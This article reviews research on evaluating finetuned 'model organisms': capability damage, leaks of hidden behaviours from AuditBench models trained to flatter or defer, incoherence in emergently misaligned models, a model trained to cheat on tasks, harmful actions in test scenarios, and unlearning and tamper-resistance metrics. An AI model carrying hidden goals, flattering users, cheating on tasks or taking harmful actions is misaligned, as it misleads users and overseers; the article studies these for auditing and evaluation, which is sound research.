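*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a 2026 research note from Arcadia Alignment, reports tests on three public collections of models. The first contains models with strong personalities, such as a poetic one. The second, AuditBench, contains models with hidden behaviours, and the third contains models that became broadly misaligned after finetuning on narrowly harmful data. The tests covered MMLU, instruction following, unnecessary refusals and perplexity on a million tokens of web text. They also scored, from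 0 to 1, how consistently a model chooses between pairs of outcomes.

Most of the models kept their MMLU scores, but none came close to its starting model on all of the tests. They were worse at following instructions and predicting web text, and their choices were less consistent. A developer who checked only MMLU would have called most of them undamaged.

Reading the outputs revealed two further problems. One AuditBench model, trained to defer to users, was based on a Qwen model that reasons before answering. The share of its outputs with a properly formed reasoning section fell from 100% to 56%. Sometimes it left out the markers around its reasoning, and sometimes it filled the section with junk tokens such as "nc" or the Chinese word for "law enforcement". It could still reason effectively when the researchers forced it to open the section properly, so it had probably kept its ability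 to reason but no longer opened the section reliably.

The other problem was that some models leaked training text. Developers had trained some AuditBench models on invented documents about an AI system called PRISM-4. When asked "What inspired the author to write this book?", a model trained to flatter users replied that the inspiration was PRISM-4's way of communicating. Of 18,584 completions from the Qwen versions, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or the invented laboratory behind it. Arcadia Alignment examined 300 of these leaks and judged 41% unrelated to the prompt. About half of those also described the model's hidden behaviour as fact.

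Together, these figures imply that about 3% of all completions gave away the secret in response to an unrelated prompt. Someone who read 100 completions would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that did. An auditing method could therefore succeed on these models even if it couldn't detect a flaw in a model that doesn't recite its training data.

One of AuditBench's makers replied that they had trained the models without reasoning, using a new chat template with no reasoning markers. This probably explains the broken reasoning sections. The maker added that AuditBench's main results all came from its Llama models. Both points are fair, but the missing markers don't explain why a model brings up PRISM-4 when asked about a book.

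Another commenter called most of the evidence weak. The commenter argued that perplexity on web text is a poor measure for models trained to chat, and that the MMLU losses were very small except in models with personalities such as humour or flattery, which might not answer exam questions in the normal way. The commenter also expected a model trained to be poetic to ignore some precise instructions, and didn't consider this a malfunction. On this view, such changes don't matter for studying extreme personalities, but the hidden behaviours are too conspicuous to test auditors well.

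That division seems right, because the benchmark results mix damage with intended changes, while the leaks are a problem for anyone who uses the models to compare auditing methods. Another team replied that it had found similar leaks in many other public model organisms. Its tool looks for completions that are far more probable under the model organism than under a reference model, and an auditor using it on AuditBench detected 73% of the hidden behaviours on average. *The Model Organism Lottery*, by Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues, also reports that how easily researchers can find a hidden behaviour by looking inside a model depends strongly on how the model was trained.

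Severe damage doesn't seem inevitable. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) applied part of the same test suite to a new model organism after each stage of its training. Training on invented documents and example answers made its choices less consistent, and reinforcement learning then did little further damage. The overall decline was much smaller than in the earlier models. The paper reports that capability stayed almost intact, but one of its two capability tests was tinyMMLU, which has only 100 questions. If 10% of the answers flip, a test of that size can reliably detect only drops of about 8 points or more.

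### Misaligned or only incoherent?

Researchers usually describe a misaligned model organism by how often it gives misaligned answers. A model that gives such answers 40% of the time might have a harmful goal that it sometimes hides, or its position might just vary from one answer to the next.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, tried to tell these apart. They wrote 175 clear questions on which a consistent model has little reason to change its mind, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and a language model sorted the answers into positions that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. If a share p of the answers takes each position, the spread of positions is:

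H = −(sum of p × ln p)

The value e^H is the effective number of positions. It is 1 if all 20 answers agree and 2 if they split evenly between two positions. Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06. A version of GPT-4.1 finetuned to write insecure code had about 2.4 positions per question (H = 0.89). When asked who it was, it gave five incompatible identities in 20 answers.

A standard capability test such as GSM8K can reveal little about how finetuning changes a model's other behavior. GPT-4.1 scored 94% on GSM8K before finetuning, and most of the finetuned versions scored between 93% and 95%. One version, trained on facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, scored 95%. Earlier researchers had reported that this model adopts Hitler's persona. But Graham and colleagues found that it is just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asks "Who am I?" as when the user asks who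 it is. The model seems to bring up Hitler in almost any context, which is different from believing that it is him.

The two least consistent models did lose capability. GSM8K scores fell by 16 points for the insecure-code model and by 20 for a model trained to cheat on tasks. Graham and colleagues therefore can't say whether these models contradict themselves because they are less capable. But when they added more written reasoning to the insecure-code model's training answers, it scored 93% on GSM8K, almost the same as the original model. It still held about 1.9 positions per question, so damage that shows up in maths can't explain the remaining inconsistency.

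In a small trial with models trained on politically slanted economics answers, mixing in harmless data brought consistency back to normal. This may be a practical control for studies of misaligned models, but a few trials aren't enough to establish it.

### Checking that a safer model still works

The same uncertainty arises when finetuning makes a model safer. De la Fuente and Conmy studied a Qwen model that was trained on Claude's answers to make it safer and was released publicly without any capability results. They found that it scored 46% on GPQA, compared with 70% for the original model. They then finetuned all the parameters of the original model in two ways, with Claude's answers alone and with some of the model's own answers mixed in. In the table below, the third row is derived from the first two.

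| | Original | Claude's answers only | Own answers mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA score | 70% | 50.5% | 65.2% |
| Parse rate | about 98% | about 71% | about 96% |
| Accuracy among parsed answers | 71% | 71% | 68% |
| Harmful actions in test scenarios | 40–46% | 1.3% | 4.8% |

The model trained only on Claude's answers failed to finish mainly on the harder questions. Dropping the unparsed outputs would therefore make this training look harmless, and slightly better than training on a mix of Claude's answers and the model's own. But on the questions it did finish, the model was less accurate than the original model was on those same questions, so it had lost accuracy as well as leaving some answers unfinished. A longer length limit would not have helped, because when the model did answer, it answered quickly.

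A model that fails to finish nearly 30% of its science answers might also fail to finish in the harm scenarios, and so appear safe. This is unlikely to explain most of the improvement, because the mixed version finished nearly all of its science answers and still took harmful actions in only 4.8% of the scenarios. That result comes from one training run, but three runs with adapters gave similar results, with an average GPQA score of 68.7% and a harm rate of 4.0%.

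GPQA covers only one kind of capability, and de la Fuente and Conmy note that the model could still reason badly on prompts that resemble the safety training. MMLU might not have shown the problem. In their experiments with a smaller model, training on another model's reasoning lowered GPQA scores but had no clear effect on a 400-question sample of MMLU.

The safety scores needed checking too. An early grader counted about twice as many harmful actions in one scenario as there really were, and its errors differed between models. In another comparison, an 8.3-point gap in harm rates between two models shrank to 0.2 points when both were tested in the same session.

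### When a chance-level score is the goal

Some safety training is meant to destroy a capability. Unlearning methods try to remove selected knowledge from a model, such as private facts about a person or information useful for biological weapons. Researchers often test them with multiple-choice questions and treat a score near chance as success. But a near-chance score has several possible causes:

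| Cause | What other tests would show |
|---|---|
| The knowledge is gone | Poor results on the removed topic in every format, and normal scores on other topics |
| The answer format is broken | Low multiple-choice scores on unrelated topics too, often with one dominant letter or many unparsed outputs |
| False facts hide the knowledge | A strong preference for particular wrong answers, and correct answers in some other formats |
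| The model refuses | Correct answers when the prompt insists on a choice |

*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of making Llama 3.1 8B forget people described on Wikipedia. WHP+, which the paper classes as obfuscation, trains the model on passages about other people with the names swapped, so that false facts compete with the true ones. DF-MCQ, the paper's own method, trains the model to give equal probability to every option in multiple-choice questions about the person. The multiple-choice tests have five options, so chance is 20%.

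| | Original | WHP+ | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, multiple choice | 74.3% | 36.7% | 18.9% |
| Entropy across the options | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| "Yes" when that is correct | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| "Yes" when "no" is correct | 30–48% | 100% | 58–66% |
| Refusals, open-ended questions | 0% | 9% | 93% |
| Right answers, related topics | 76.7% | 73.1% | 63.2% |

Entropy uses the same formula as H above, applied to the probabilities of the five options. It is 0 if one option has all the probability and ln 5 (about 1.61) if all five are equally likely.

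The average accuracy of 36.7% after WHP+ shows that some knowledge remained accessible, but results varied widely between pairs of people. Accuracy rose from 48.7% to 71.8% for one pair and fell from 100% to 18.2% for another. Accuracy on the second pair was also 18.2% after DF-MCQ, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have called both methods a success there. But the entropy after WHP+ was only 1.22, because the model put 39% of its probability on the false answers it had learned.

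Yes-or-no tests need both true and false statements. After WHP+, the model said yes to every statement about the target people, so it would score 100% on a test made only of true ones.

DF-MCQ looks much better, but its multiple-choice results are partly a product of its training, which rewarded the flat probabilities that the test measures. The open-ended refusals are more independent evidence because the training used only multiple-choice questions, but a model can learn to refuse questions about a person while keeping the facts. When the prompt made the model choose, it said yes more often to true statements than to false ones. This could be due to remaining knowledge, sensible guessing from names or, with only 23 true statements, luck. Brief retraining on unrelated facts would be a stronger test of whether the knowledge is still there.

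The last row of the table shows a side effect of DF-MCQ on questions that come from the same Wikipedia pages but aren't about the person, such as where a German village is. The score on these questions fell by 13.5 points, or nearly a quarter of the headroom, although the model did about as well as before on open-ended versions of such questions. Sun and colleagues attribute this to training on multiple-choice questions alone. The model had evidently learned to spread its probability evenly even on questions it was supposed to answer.

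To claim that unlearning succeeded, researchers need at least two tests of retained ability in the same format as the test of removal. One should cover unrelated subjects, because those scores would also fall if the model had lost the ability to answer in that format. The other should cover closely related knowledge, such as ordinary biology if the aim was to remove information about biological weapons. Open-ended versions of both tests help to distinguish lost knowledge from a change in how the model picks letters in multiple-choice questions. To claim that these abilities survived, researchers also need to set a non-inferiority margin in advance, which is the largest drop in score they would accept.

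### Tracking safety and capability during finetuning

If developers publish a model's parameters, other people can finetune it to restore knowledge that the developers removed. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) tests how well models resist this by measuring safety and capability before finetuning and after every 100 steps, up to step 500. Testing only at the end would give the same result for a model that resisted for 400 steps and one that failed after 50. Scores also fell and partly recovered during finetuning, so any single measurement could be misleading.

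They define safety as the share of wrong answers on WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. Capability is the average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC, with 100 questions from each benchmark. At each step, they multiply the two:

score = safety × capability

The overall result is the area under this score during finetuning, and the reported values correspond to an average over the steps. Multiplying safety by capability at each step prevents a model from scoring well by being safe at one step and capable at another. It also penalises a model that is safe only because it no longer works.

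Developers trained one of the 11 models to resist tampering, using a method called TAR. Its average safety was 0.917, which would look excellent by itself, but its average capability was 0.144 and it came last overall. Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that TAR achieves safety at the expense of the model's functionality.

A safety score of 0.917 means the model got only 8.3% of the weapons questions right, when guessing among four options would give 25%. The capability score of 14.4% is also below chance, so many of the outputs probably contained no readable answer. The parse rate would show whether that is right.

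The score also gives credit for guessing. A model that guesses on four-option questions has a safety of 0.75 and a capability of 0.25, so it scores 0.19. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.194, and the best model scored only 0.358. If capability were instead the share of questions that the model can answer without guessing, as in the know-or-guess formula, a pure guesser's capability and score would both be zero.

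Small differences in the ranking don't mean much. Dahlgren and Muhamed report that a Llama 3 model with another defence did better than an undefended Llama 3.1 model, scoring 0.321 against 0.316. But changing the number of training examples per step moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than four times that gap.

Multiplying safety by capability can also hide which of the two changed. A model with a safety of 0.75 and a capability of 0.40 scores 0.30, and so does one with a safety of 0.50 and a capability of 0.60. The first may score at chance on the weapons questions and not much better on anything else, while the second is more useful and more dangerous. Dahlgren and Muhamed publish both curves for each model, and anyone choosing between models should compare those before the combined score.
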